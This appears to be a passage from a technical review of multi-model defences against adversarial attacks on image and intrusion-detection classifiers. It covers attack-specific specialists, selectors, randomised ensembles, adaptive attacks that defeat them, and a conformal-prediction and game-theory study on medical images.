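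The PROTECTOR system first uses a classifier to predict the type of perturbation in the input, then uses the specialist model for that type to predict the label. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it outperformed earlier defences based on adversarial training by more than 5% against the union of $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

Maini and colleagues also analyse an attacker who targets both stages. The same perturbation has to mislead the first classifier and then fool the specialist that receives the image, and these aims conflict. With the CIFAR-10 budgets used earlier, for example, an $\ell_1$ attacker has a budget of 12 and might want to reach the $\ell_\infty$ specialist, which is weak against $\ell_1$ attacks. The perturbation should be spread thinly to pass as $\ell_\infty$ noise, but spreading the budget evenly over all 3,072 values changes each by only 1/255, and the specialist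 was trained against changes of 8/255. The attacker would have to find a less even perturbation that still passes as $\ell_\infty$ noise, which is harder than fooling either stage alone but may be possible.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)*, blend the specialists instead of choosing one. Their selector, called a gate, is a ResNet-18 that looks at the image and gives each specialist $E_i$ a weight $w_i$. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the system's output is

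$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\,E_i(x).$$

The specialists cover $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, simulated fog and simulated snow, each at two strengths, alongside an undefended network. After training these networks separately, Xu and colleagues train the gate and the last layer of every specialist together, using attacks computed on the whole system. The gate learns weights that lower the loss and does not need to classify the attack. Xu and colleagues do not report how often it gives the most weight to the right specialist. Blending requires running every specialist on every image, so it takes far more computation than a single model.

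The CIFAR-10 results below use an $\ell_2$ budget of 1 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255:

| Model | Clean | PGD, $\ell_2$ | PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ specialist | 80.73% | 47.97% | 39.29% | 20.88% | 30.55% |
| $\ell_\infty$ specialist | 81.28% | 35.57% | 48.01% | 16.83% | 34.44% |
| Fog specialist | 87.57% | 0.15% | 0.17% | 88.44% | 48.56% |
| Snow specialist | 80.84% | 0.30% | 0.28% | 61.51% | 82.69% |
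| Joint training, worst-case | 69.88% | 37.85% | 37.40% | 60.75% | 53.04% |
| MoRE | 83.12% | 47.03% | 40.86% | 65.21% | 61.97% |

PGD had full access to the system here, so it could exploit both the gate and the specialists. The black-box attack RayS was weaker than PGD, leaving 46.30% accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ budget, so there is no sign of gradient masking.

MoRE beats joint training in every column, but it does not get the full benefit of its specialists. Under $\ell_\infty$ PGD it is 7 percentage points below the $\ell_\infty$ specialist. The gaps under fog and snow are larger, at 23 and 21 points, even though these effects do not adapt to the gate. Either the gate gives too much weight to the wrong specialists, or the joint fine-tuning damaged the right ones.

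The joint training baseline also looks weak. Its clean accuracy is 69.88%, compared with 80.4% for Croce and Hein's worst-case network, though they used a smaller $\ell_2$ budget and no weather effects. When Xu and colleagues left out the weather effects, MoRE was ahead under $\ell_2$ PGD but slightly behind worst-case training under $\ell_\infty$ PGD, with 41.95% against 42.43%. They do not report union accuracy.

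### Predicting the best defence

A selector can also predict which defence will work without first identifying the attack. *DYNAMITE* (Chen, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) does this for intrusion detectors, which look for malicious activity in network traffic. The selector takes a row of numbers describing the traffic and chooses among nine general defences, such as PGD training, added noise and simplified inputs, so this is not a family with one model per attack.

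To train the selector, the researchers altered traffic records with six attacks, including FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, at a budget of 0.1. They ran all nine defences on these records and labelled each one with the defence that performed best. They then trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, to predict the label from the traffic features. They tested the selector on the same attacks at budgets of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.3.

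*SAGE* (Chen, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) extends the system to nine attacks and ten defences. It labels only some of the records for training the selector, favouring those that an initial classifier is uncertain about. This saves a lot of work because labelling a record requires running every defence on it. In some tests, training on 1% of the labels matched or beat training on all of them.

The scores below are macro F1 averaged over the attacks. Macro F1 accounts for both missed detections and false alarms, and counts every class of traffic equally. The last column shows the score a perfect selector would get by picking the best defence in hindsight.

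| System and dataset | No defence | Best single defence | Selector | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DYNAMITE, UNSW-NB15 | 38.10 | 69.59 | 77.49 | 79.20 |
| DYNAMITE, WUSTL-IIoT | 32.28 | 58.52 | 66.73 | 75.23 |
| SAGE, UNSW-NB15 | 35.79 | 76.23 | 85.03 | 93.40 |
| SAGE, WUSTL-IIoT | 30.19 | 59.49 | 61.43 | 83.33 |
| SAGE, X-IIoTID | 18.01 | 80.25 | 84.85 | 95.85 |
| SAGE, Edge-IIoTset | 70.56 | 79.65 | 82.61 | 86.45 |

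Selection improves scores by 2 to 9 points over the best single defence. The headline figures are much larger, 65.8% for DYNAMITE and 201% for SAGE, because they average the percentage improvements across the attacks on one dataset, WUSTL-IIoT. The DeepFool attack accounts for most of both averages. Against it, DYNAMITE raised the score from 5.61 to 25.37 (352%) and SAGE raised it from 2.13 to 40.47 (1,800%). Without DeepFool, DYNAMITE's average improvement on that dataset would be about 8.5%. SAGE did worse than the best single defence against five of the nine attacks there, including FGSM and PGD.

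Neither paper reports how often the selector picks the best defence. The reported score is also an indirect measure. It is the average of the defences' F1 scores, weighted by how many records each one received, rather than the F1 score of the system's own answers.

On Edge-IIoTset, even a perfect selector scored only 10.44 under DeepFool because none of the ten defences withstood the attack. A family can protect against an attack only if at least one of its models withstands it.

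Chen and colleagues also tested SAGE's selector on attacks missing from its training. On WUSTL-IIoT, the score under DeepFool was 36.24 when the selector had trained on DeepFool examples and 0.99 when it had not. The defences were the same in both cases, so the selector was sending the records to the wrong ones. Withholding DeepFool and two other attacks lowered the average over all nine attacks by less than 4 points. That average hides the failure under DeepFool, which matters because an attacker would use the attack that works.

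Both studies tested every defence on the same prepared attack datasets. Neither study adapted its attacks to the selector or to the defence it chose, so the scores are weak evidence of how the system would perform against an attacker who knows how it works.

### Choosing at random

Random selection needs no recognition at all. The hope is that an attacker who cannot predict which model will answer has to guess. Suppose that a system has $n$ equally likely models, and that an attack aimed at one of them always fools that model and fools each of the others with probability $t$. Ignoring ordinary mistakes, the system's accuracy is

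$$A = \frac{n-1}{n}\,(1-t).$$

With four models and no transfer between them, accuracy on adversarial examples is 75%. If half of the examples that fool one model also fool each of the others, accuracy falls to 37.5%. Adding models has limited value because accuracy can never exceed $1-t$, where $t$ is the fraction of examples that transfer. With $t = 0.5$, going from four models to 20 raises accuracy only to 47.5%.

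Srisakaokul and colleagues built MulDef after finding that new attacks fooled their retrained networks. The system picks one of five networks at random for each input. On CIFAR-10, an FGSM example fooled an average of 2.47 of the five networks. If it always fools the network it targets, it also fools about 37% of the others, and the formula then gives an accuracy of 51%. The measured accuracy was 49.99%. Accuracy stopped improving at seven to ten networks, as expected from the formula.

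Srisakaokul and colleagues tested MulDef in two ways. They first aimed each attack at one network at a time and reported the result for the most damaging choice. They then computed each attack on the sum of all five networks' losses:

| Attack | Target | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One network | 64.12% | 49.99% |
| PGD | One network | 73.51% | 55.91% |
| FGSM | All five | 65.30% | 35.27% |
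| PGD | All five | 22.40% | 22.69% |

PGD lowers accuracy the most when it takes every network into account. Accuracy then falls to about 22%, which is higher than that of the original networks but, on MNIST, far below the 89.3% of Mądry and colleagues' single PGD-trained network at the same budget.

The family's protection also depended on the attack used to build it. When Srisakaokul and colleagues built the MNIST family from Carlini-Wagner examples instead of FGSM examples, its accuracy under FGSM was 14.96%, hardly better than the original network's 11.46%. Random selection cannot protect a family in which almost every member has the same weakness.

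Another drawback of drawing a new model for every input is that an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly may need only one wrong answer. If each attempt has a 75% chance of a correct answer, the chance of five correct answers in a row is 24%.

Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *'What's in the box?!'*, avoid this by making the random choice once, when they deploy a model. Each customer or device gets one model from a set, and an attacker who obtains it learns little about how to attack the others. The models have to be "adversarially disjoint", meaning that attacks hardly transfer between them.

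To achieve this, Abdelnabi and Fritz train the models together and penalise transfer directly. For every pair, they take a step along model $j$'s gradient and add any resulting increase in model $i$'s loss to the training loss:

$$\max\big(L_i(x + \varepsilon\,\nabla_x L_j,\; y) - L_i(x, y),\; 0\big).$$

A second version of the penalty imitates the sign step that $\ell_\infty$ attacks use. Another penalty pushes the models' gradients to point in different directions, but it did not work alone. In a set of three models, accuracy under attacks from the other models was 21% with only the gradient-direction penalty, 85.9% with only the transfer penalties and 96.2% with both.

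In a test of four disjoint CIFAR-10 models under 20-step PGD with a budget of about 8/255, accuracy averaged 92.7% when the attack targeted another model in the set and 0% when it targeted the model being evaluated. The average over all combinations was 69.6%, close to the ideal 75%. Four adversarially trained models averaged 55.6% in the same test. The disjoint models also had higher clean accuracy, 94.0% compared with 85.3%.

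But none of the disjoint models is robust by itself. When Abdelnabi and Fritz computed an attack on all four together, accuracy fell to about 0% on every model. Their averages imply that the adversarially trained models kept about 45% accuracy under direct attack, and that accuracy does not depend on keeping any copy secret. Disjoint models are therefore a better choice only if the attacker can obtain few of them, since an attacker with two of the four would already lower the average accuracy to roughly 47%.

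### Attacking the whole system

The general objection to all these systems is that an attacker can target the combined system, which may not inherit the robustness of its parts. Tramèr and Boneh note in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to a different type of perturbation, may be robust to neither.

Averaging the outputs of two specialists can fail under both of the attacks they were trained against. Suppose there are two labels and that, under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the $\ell_\infty$ specialist gives the correct label a probability of 0.6, while the $\ell_1$ specialist gives it 0.1. The average is 0.35, so the system answers wrongly. If the probabilities are reversed under an $\ell_1$ attack, the system is wrong again. This can happen because a vulnerable specialist is often more confident in its wrong answer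 than the robust one is in the right answer.

A selector creates a similar problem if the attacker can control it. In the worst case, the attacker can steer an image to whichever member is easiest to fool, so the system is no more robust than its weakest member. If the family includes the undefended model, the system could have no robustness at all.

Random selection removes the attacker's control over which model runs, but it makes robustness harder to measure. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) examined a method by Pinot and colleagues (2020) that had appeared to work very well. In this method, the developer trains one network against PGD in the usual way, then trains a second on adversarial examples computed on the first. The system uses the first network about 90% of the time and the second otherwise.

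The usual test for such a system is PGD on the average of the models' losses, weighted by how often the system uses each model. This attack can miss perturbations that would fool one of the models. Suppose an attacker can change two pixels by $d_1$ and $d_2$, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, and the system picks one of two models with equal probability. The first model errs when $d_1$ exceeds 0.8, and the second errs when $d_2$ does.

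| Perturbation | Average loss | Models fooled |
|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.65 | Neither |
| (1, 0) | 0.58 | The first |

These are cross-entropy losses for models whose scores are $0.8 - d_1$ and $0.8 - d_2$. The perturbation with the highest average loss brings both models close to misclassifying the image, but neither does, so the measured accuracy on this image is 100%. The true figure is 50%, because changing only the first pixel makes one model misclassify it.

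Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack that considers the models one at a time and keeps a change only if it does not raise the system's expected accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the results for a small ResNet were:

| System | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One PGD-trained network | PGD | 45.66% |
| Randomised pair | PGD on the average loss | 61.10% |
| Randomised pair | Attack designed for random systems | 40.71% |

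The apparent gain of 15 points was actually a loss of 5. The pair was also worse than the single network in all ten combinations of architecture and norm tested on CIFAR-10. Giving averaged PGD more random starts did not strengthen the attack, and the pair's accuracy was slightly higher, at 62.95%. More starts find a higher average loss, but the average loss is the wrong quantity to maximise, as in the two-pixel example.

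The same attack shows that the formula for random selection can overestimate accuracy. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three networks that other researchers had trained to have different vulnerabilities. Each had about 87% accuracy on examples aimed at another member and 0% on examples aimed at itself, so the formula predicts 58% accuracy for the system. The attack reduced it to 14.88%. Perturbations aimed at one network rarely fooled the others, but some perturbations could fool several at once. MulDef's 22% accuracy under PGD may therefore be too high as well, since that test also combined the networks' losses.

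AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, can greatly overestimate the robustness of a system that chooses among models at random. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small image-denoising network in front of an adversarially trained classifier and trained only this front end, for at most one epoch. They combined three such models into a system that picks one at random. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the system's accuracy was 90.8% under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an adaptive attack that computed the adversarial examples without the front end.

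The cause was gradient masking by the front ends, but random selection made the masking harder to detect. For a single model with a front end, AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks left accuracy at 92.4%, while the gradient-free Square attack lowered it to 41.0%, a clear sign of masking. For the random system, Square lowered accuracy only from 92.4% to 90.8%, probably because the attack compares outputs before and after a change, and the two outputs may come from different models.

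The result shows that a high AutoAttack score is poor evidence that a randomised family is robust. It does not show that every attack-specific family is equally weak, because these models were not such a family. Boytsov and colleagues found that AutoAttack worked much better on random systems without front ends, so it can still be useful for testing some randomised models.

### When mixing helps

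Random selection also has theoretical support. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, Pinot and colleagues used game theory to show that a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one if the attacker's strategy is deterministic. Meunier and colleagues (2021) then removed the assumptions about the attacker's strategy. These results concern what some mixture could achieve and do not guarantee that a particular set of trained networks will benefit from random selection.

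For two models, it is easy to work out when mixing helps. Let the system use the first model with probability $\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is at least one half, and the second the rest of the time. The attacker knows both models and $\alpha$ but not which model will answer. Every image then falls into one of five groups:

| What the attacker can do | Accuracy of the first model alone | Accuracy of the mixture |
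|---|---|---|
| Fool neither model | 1 | 1 |
| Fool only the second | 1 | $\alpha$ |
| Fool only the first | 0 | $1-\alpha$ |
| Fool either, but not both with one perturbation | 0 | $1-\alpha$ |
| Fool both with one perturbation | 0 | 0 |

Compared with the first model alone, the mixture loses $1-\alpha$ on each image where the attacker can fool only the second model. It gains the same amount on each image where the attacker can fool the first model but not both at once. Mixing therefore helps exactly when the images with a gain outnumber those with a loss.

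Pinot and colleagues' pair fails this test because the second network was trained statically, only on examples made against the first. If an attacker could always fool the second network without weakening the attack on the first, the pair's accuracy would be $0.9 \times 45.66\% = 41.1\%$. The measured accuracy was 40.71%, so the second network seems to have contributed almost nothing. Dbouk and Shanbhag likewise found that the best policy was to always use the first network.

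Making the second model robust may not be enough. Boytsov and colleagues mixed three adversarially trained networks with very different architectures and no front ends. The networks averaged 52% accuracy under PGD, and the mixture reached 47% under AutoAttack. A mixture's true robust accuracy cannot be lower than the weighted average of its members' true robust accuracies, so the small drop presumably reflects the stronger attack. But the results show no sign of the gain that would appear if the networks' weaknesses really differed.

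Mixing a PGD model with an FGSM model that PGD can defeat creates the same situation as Pinot and colleagues' pair. Specialists for different perturbation sets are better candidates for mixing. In Tramèr and Boneh's simplified data, the strong-feature classifier has an accuracy of 0% and the weak-feature classifier 2.3% when the attacker can choose either attack for each input. Choosing between the two classifiers at random raises accuracy to about 46%, because neither attack usually fools both. That is still below the 50% from always giving the same label.

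## A test of FGSM, PGD and SPSA models on medical images

Luo and colleagues trained an undefended model and one model each against FGSM, PGD and SPSA, and tested all four on medical images. They released the study in 2024 and revised it in 2025, adding more attacks and methods. Their main measure is how many labels a model must list to be reasonably sure of including the right one. They also used game theory to work out which model, or random mixture of models, a defender should use when the attacker chooses the attack.

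The images come from MedMNIST, a collection of medical images reduced to 28 × 28 pixels:

| Dataset | Images of | Number of images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Colon tissue | 97,176 | 9 |
| OrganAMNIST | Abdominal CT scans | 34,561 | 11 |
| TissueMNIST | Kidney cortex cells | 236,386 | 8 |

For each dataset, Luo and colleagues trained four ResNet-18 networks for 60 epochs. They tested every network on clean images and on images attacked with FGSM, PGD, SPSA and Carlini-Wagner. None of the networks had trained against Carlini-Wagner. They do not report the budget or the number of steps for any attack, so their figures are hard to compare with those of other studies.

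### Label sets instead of single answers

Conformal prediction is a method for turning a classifier's output into a set of labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, here 90%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, stresses that the method needs no assumptions about the model and very few about the data. The version that Luo and colleagues use has four steps:

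1. Set aside some labelled images for calibration, and don't train on them.
2. Give every possible label $y$ of an image $x$ a score $s(x, y)$, which is low if the model finds the label plausible.
3. Compute the score of the correct label for each of the $n$ calibration images, and take the $\lceil 0.9(n+1) \rceil$-th smallest as the threshold $q$.
4. For a new image, list every label whose score is at most $q$.

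With 99 calibration images, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the new image comes from the same source, the score of its correct label is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when added to the other 99. That score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct label. The only assumption is that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

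Coverage is the share of sets that contain the correct label. A bad model can have good coverage by listing many labels. On PathMNIST, PGD reduced the undefended model's accuracy to 12.76%, but coverage was 91.00% because the sets contained 6.86 of the nine labels on average. A set that large is of little use to a doctor, so at equal coverage a smaller set is better. Reaching 90% coverage by picking labels at random would take an average of 8.1 labels on PathMNIST, 9.9 on OrganAMNIST and 7.2 on TissueMNIST.

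Luo and colleagues mainly use adaptive prediction sets (APS). A label's APS score is the total probability of all the labels ranked above it, plus a random fraction of its own probability. Suppose the fraction is one half and the model gives three labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for one image. Their scores are 0.30, 0.75 and 0.95, so a threshold of 0.8 gives a set of two labels. If the probabilities for a second image are 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01, the scores are 0.48, 0.975 and 0.995, and the set has one label. Confident mistakes on some images make the sets larger on others. If the correct label is often one with a probability of only 0.03, as in the second image, the threshold has to rise to about 0.975, and the first image then gets all three labels.

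The 90% rate is an average over all images. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that coverage can be lower for some kinds of input and higher for others, although APS tends to spread it more evenly than other common scores. To check for this, Luo and colleagues group the test images by set size and report the largest gap between any group's coverage and 90%. For the undefended model under PGD on PathMNIST, overall coverage in the revised study was 90.95%, but the largest gap was 70 percentage points, meaning that in at least one group only about 20% of the sets contained the correct label. The largest gap for the SPSA model was 6 points.

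### Set sizes when the attack is known

If the defender knows which attack to expect, they can run the same attack on the calibration images. The calibration and test images are then exchangeable again, and coverage returns to about 90% for every model. These are the average set sizes with APS:

| Dataset | Test images | Undefended | FGSM model | PGD model | SPSA model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
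| OrganAMNIST | FGSM | 8.08 | 1.48 | 1.43 | 1.53 |
| | PGD | 8.90 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.50 |
| | SPSA | 7.69 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 7.74 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 1.40 |
| | Clean | 1.27 | 1.29 | 1.24 | 1.26 |
| PathMNIST | FGSM | 5.81 | 2.99 | 3.28 | 2.87 |
| | PGD | 6.86 | 3.04 | 3.23 | 2.73 |
| | SPSA | 4.86 | 2.99 | 3.05 | 2.26 |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 5.19 | 3.06 | 3.00 | 2.18 |
| | Clean | 2.19 | 2.17 | 2.25 | 2.12 |
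| TissueMNIST | FGSM | 5.91 | 5.42 | 5.30 | 6.50 |
| | PGD | 5.91 | 5.41 | 5.27 | 6.51 |
| | SPSA | 5.90 | 5.43 | 5.26 | 6.51 |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 5.71 | 5.22 | 5.24 | 6.07 |
| | Clean | 2.74 | 2.73 | 2.71 | 2.75 |

Adversarial training reduced the sets on OrganAMNIST from about eight labels to one or two. It hardly helped on TissueMNIST, where the best models' sets under attack still contained more than five of the eight labels. The SPSA model did worse on TissueMNIST than the undefended model under all four attacks.

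The best model depends much more on the dataset than on the attack. The SPSA model has the smallest sets in every PathMNIST row. The PGD model is best or tied on OrganAMNIST and TissueMNIST, except under the Carlini-Wagner attack, where the FGSM model is slightly ahead. A selector that always identified the attack correctly would therefore gain almost nothing. On PathMNIST, it would always choose the SPSA model. On the other two datasets, it would improve on the PGD model only under Carlini-Wagner, where its sets would be smaller by 0.03 labels on OrganAMNIST and 0.02 on TissueMNIST.

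In nine cases, a model is tested against the attack used in its training. That model has the smallest sets in three of them, counting one tie, but never when the attack is FGSM. Three of nine is what one would expect if the choice of training attack made no difference.

Small differences in the table mean little. Under FGSM on PathMNIST, the FGSM model was ahead of the SPSA model in the 2024 version, with 2.91 labels against 2.92, but is behind it in the revised version, with 2.99 against 2.87. The reported margins of error, about 0.04 labels on PathMNIST, do not seem to include variation between training runs, since the margins for coverage match the sampling error of a single test on 1,436 images. The SPSA model's lead of 0.7 to 0.8 labels under SPSA and Carlini-Wagner is too large to be sampling error. But if Luo and colleagues trained each model only once, another training run might have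 put a different model ahead.

### Smaller sets do not mean higher accuracy

The 2024 version also reports how often each model's top label was correct:

| Dataset | Attack | Undefended | FGSM model | PGD model | SPSA model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OrganAMNIST | FGSM | 27.36% | 80.93% | 83.34% | 80.49% |
| | PGD | 14.86% | 81.47% | 83.96% | 80.77% |
| | SPSA | 31.70% | 82.76% | 84.92% | 82.61% |
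| PathMNIST | FGSM | 22.28% | 61.68% | 61.44% | 58.04% |
| | PGD | 12.76% | 61.60% | 62.20% | 61.11% |
| | SPSA | 46.57% | 59.45% | 64.42% | 69.36% |

The specialist models look better when judged by accuracy than by set size. On PathMNIST, each was the most accurate model against its own attack, although the FGSM and PGD models led by less than a percentage point. Against PGD, the PGD model was slightly more accurate than the SPSA model, but its sets were larger, averaging 3.20 labels compared with 2.72.

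The two measures can disagree because accuracy depends only on the top label, while APS uses all the probabilities. When a model's top label is wrong, the size of the set depends on how many labels the model ranks above the correct one. Luo and colleagues also suggest that APS gives a lot of weight to the small probabilities of low-ranked labels, which could enlarge the sets of a model that is good mainly at picking the top label.

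The choice of score can reverse the ranking. Luo and colleagues also tested RSCP, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image and averages their scores. Under FGSM attack on PathMNIST, switching from APS to RSCP moved the SPSA model from the smallest prediction sets (2.87 labels) to the largest (7.88), and the undefended model from the largest to the smallest (6.26).

### One threshold for several possible attacks

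A defender may not know which attack to expect, so Luo and colleagues calibrate each model separately on clean images and on each of the four attacks, then use the largest of the five thresholds for every image. If a model's thresholds were 0.90, 0.96, 0.94, 0.93 and 0.88, it would use 0.96.

The proof that this preserves coverage is short. Let $q_j$ be the threshold for attack $j$ and $q$ the largest threshold. Since $q \ge q_j$, every label that passes $q_j$ also passes $q$, so the set $\Gamma_q(x')$ for an attacked image $x'$ contains the set $\Gamma_{q_j}(x')$. If the attacker uses attack $j$, then

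$$P\big(y \in \Gamma_q(x')\big) \;\ge\; P\big(y \in \Gamma_{q_j}(x')\big) \;\ge\; 0.9.$$

The second inequality is the usual guarantee for calibration and test images that went through the same attack, so it holds only for attacks on the list, run with the same settings and against the same source model. PGD with a larger budget counts as a different attack and could need a threshold above $q$.

*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives conditions under which coverage stays within a chosen tolerance when the calibration attack and the test attack differ in strength.

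The proof also assumes that the attacker picks an attack without looking at the image. Under each of the five conditions, up to 10% of the sets may miss the correct label. If the misses occur on different images under different conditions, an attacker who chooses separately for each image could make up to 50% of the sets miss the correct label. A defender could prevent this by computing the threshold from the highest score that each calibration image's correct label gets under any condition.

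Not knowing the attack costs the undefended model far more than it costs the SPSA model. These are the average set sizes on PathMNIST with APS:

| Test images | Undefended, known attack | Undefended, unknown attack | SPSA model, known attack | SPSA model, unknown attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.81 | 7.68 | 2.87 | 2.90 |
| PGD | 6.86 | 6.77 | 2.73 | 2.77 |
| SPSA | 4.86 | 7.61 | 2.26 | 2.70 |
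| Carlini-Wagner | 5.19 | 8.01 | 2.18 | 2.66 |
| Clean | 2.19 | 8.05 | 2.12 | 2.40 |

The undefended model's threshold has to be high enough for PGD attacks, which makes its prediction sets almost useless on clean images. They list eight of the nine labels and always contain the correct one.

Clean images can also set the threshold. On TissueMNIST, the PGD model's coverage was 89.93% on clean images but 94% to 96% under the attacks, so the clean images must have required the highest threshold. The model is probably more confident on clean images, which gives its mistakes there higher APS scores. This threshold increased the model's sets under PGD from 5.27 labels to 6.41, making them larger than the undefended model's sets, which had 5.91.

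With APS, coverage stayed close to 90% or above it in every test. With RSCP, coverage fell far below the guarantee in one case, reaching only 56.27% for the undefended model under PGD on PathMNIST, although PGD was on the list. Sampling error on 1,436 images cannot explain a gap of 34 points, so the calibration and test images, or their scores, must have differed in a way the proof does not allow. The three attack-specific models had essentially 100% coverage in the same test, but only by listing more than seven of the nine labels.

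The methods VRCP-I and VRCP-C also had unstable coverage. VRCP-I's coverage was lowest, at 68.99%, for the SPSA model under the Carlini-Wagner attack on TissueMNIST. Luo and colleagues therefore used only APS and RSCP for the game.

### Maximum and minimum classifiers

Besides the four trained models, the defender in the game can use two classifiers that combine models. For each label $y$, they take the highest or the lowest output that any of the combined models gives it:

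$$f_{\max}(x)[y] = \max_j f_j(x)[y], \qquad f_{\min}(x)[y] = \min_j f_j(x)[y].$$

Suppose one model gives three labels probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The maximum classifier's outputs are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, so it picks the first label, which has a high probability under one model. The minimum classifier's outputs are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, so it picks the second label, which has a probability of at least 0.2 under both models. Neither set of outputs adds up to 1, so both need rescaling to serve as probabilities.

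A single model can make the maximum classifier fail by being confidently wrong, or the minimum classifier fail by wrongly ruling out the correct label. Both classifiers also have to run every combined model on every image.

### The game between attacker and defender

The defender picks one of the six classifiers, and the attacker picks one of the four attacks or leaves the images clean. The average set size is the attacker's payoff and the defender's loss, so this is a zero-sum game. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. A strategy can be a single choice or a random mix of choices with fixed probabilities.

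Luo and colleagues estimate the set size for every pair of choices on a separate evaluation set, solve the game, and apply the defender's strategy to the test images. Each classifier uses its largest threshold. If every threshold gives at least 90% coverage, so does any random mixture of the classifiers.

For PathMNIST with APS, the estimated set sizes are:

| Defender's choice | Clean | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | Carlini-Wagner | Largest |
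|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 7.98 | 7.63 | 6.71 | 7.65 | 7.93 | 7.98 |
| FGSM model | 2.22 | 2.96 | 2.99 | 2.92 | 2.92 | 2.99 |
| PGD model | 2.10 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 3.53 | 3.49 | 3.61 |
| SPSA model | 2.38 | 2.85 | 2.76 | 2.62 | 2.64 | 2.85 |
| Maximum | 2.30 | 2.89 | 2.80 | 2.69 | 2.74 | 2.89 |
| Minimum | 2.07 | 3.00 | 2.97 | 2.89 | 2.88 | 3.00 |

The undefended model's figure under SPSA comes from the matching table for the test images, and the solution doesn't depend on it.

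The SPSA model has the smallest worst case, 2.85 labels, which occurs under FGSM. Although it was trained on SPSA, it is also the best model against FGSM. Neither the attacker nor the defender can do better by switching alone, so FGSM and the SPSA model form the equilibrium, and neither side needs to randomise.

The SPSA model is only 0.04 labels ahead of the maximum classifier, about the size of the sampling error. On the test images, the two had 2.87 and 2.90 labels under FGSM. The SPSA model is still more practical because it needs only one forward pass. Luo and colleagues also compare the equilibrium with picking a classifier uniformly at random, which would give 3.82 labels under FGSM. This is a weak baseline because it uses the undefended model one time in six.

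### A game that needs a mixture

With RSCP, the PathMNIST game has no solution in single choices:

| Defender's choice | Clean | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | Carlini-Wagner | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 7.05 | 6.33 | 6.23 | 6.39 | 6.63 | 7.05 |
| FGSM model | 7.57 | 6.89 | 6.91 | 6.93 | 7.25 | 7.57 |
| PGD model | 6.91 | 7.56 | 7.56 | 7.56 | 7.56 | 7.56 |
| SPSA model | 8.84 | 7.86 | 7.87 | 7.90 | 8.26 | 8.84 |
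| Maximum | 8.70 | 7.67 | 7.65 | 7.70 | 8.03 | 8.70 |
| Minimum | 8.23 | 8.00 | 8.02 | 8.01 | 8.28 | 8.28 |

The undefended model has the smallest worst case, 7.05 labels, which occurs on clean images. But if the attacker always left the images clean, the defender would switch to the PGD model, which needs 6.91 labels. The attacker would then switch to an attack, and the defender would return to the undefended model.

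Suppose the defender uses the undefended model with probability $p$ and the PGD model otherwise. The expected set sizes on clean images and under Carlini-Wagner are

$$7.05p + 6.91(1-p) \quad\text{and}\quad 6.63p + 7.56(1-p).$$

The average set sizes on clean images and under Carlini-Wagner are equal, at about 6.995 labels, when $p = 0.65/1.07 \approx 0.607$. With this mixture, the other three attacks give smaller sets, between 6.75 and 6.85 labels. The attacker's best strategy is to leave the images clean about 87% of the time and use Carlini-Wagner about 13% of the time. Against that strategy, the undefended and PGD models both average 6.995 labels and the other four classifiers average more than 7.5, so the defender cannot get smaller sets by switching models.

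Mixing lowers the worst case from 7.05 labels to about 7.00, a reduction of less than 1%. On the test images, the worst case is 7.00 for the same mixture and 7.04 for the undefended model alone. The APS solution on the same dataset needs only 2.85 labels, so switching from RSCP to APS helps far more than finding the best mixture for RSCP.

The solution shows the problem with using set size as the payoff. The attacker's main strategy is to leave the images alone, because the undefended model's sets are larger on clean images than under any attack. An attack that makes the model confidently wrong can produce a small set without the correct label, which is dangerous in medicine but counts as a success for the defender. The coverage guarantee is supposed to prevent this, but Luo and colleagues do not report coverage for the games. In their separate test, RSCP coverage for the undefended model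 under PGD was 56.27%, and the defender uses that model 61% of the time at equilibrium. The sets in the game were larger (6.23 labels compared with 4.08), so coverage may have been better.

On TissueMNIST, the solution is to always use the undefended model, with a worst case of 5.92 labels under APS and 5.69 under RSCP, so adversarial training doesn't help in these games. On OrganAMNIST with RSCP, the solution is to always use the PGD model, with 1.58 labels. Luo and colleagues conclude that the best strategy is often to use one robust model. Every game except PathMNIST with RSCP does have a single-model solution, but on TissueMNIST that model is the undefended one.

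### Which model the attacks targeted

Most of the study's algorithms compute the attacks on the undefended model $f_0$. If the experiments did the same, the attack-specific models were tested only against transfer attacks. But one algorithm in the revised version, for unknown attacks, computes them on the defended model, and the description of the experiments doesn't make clear which model was used.

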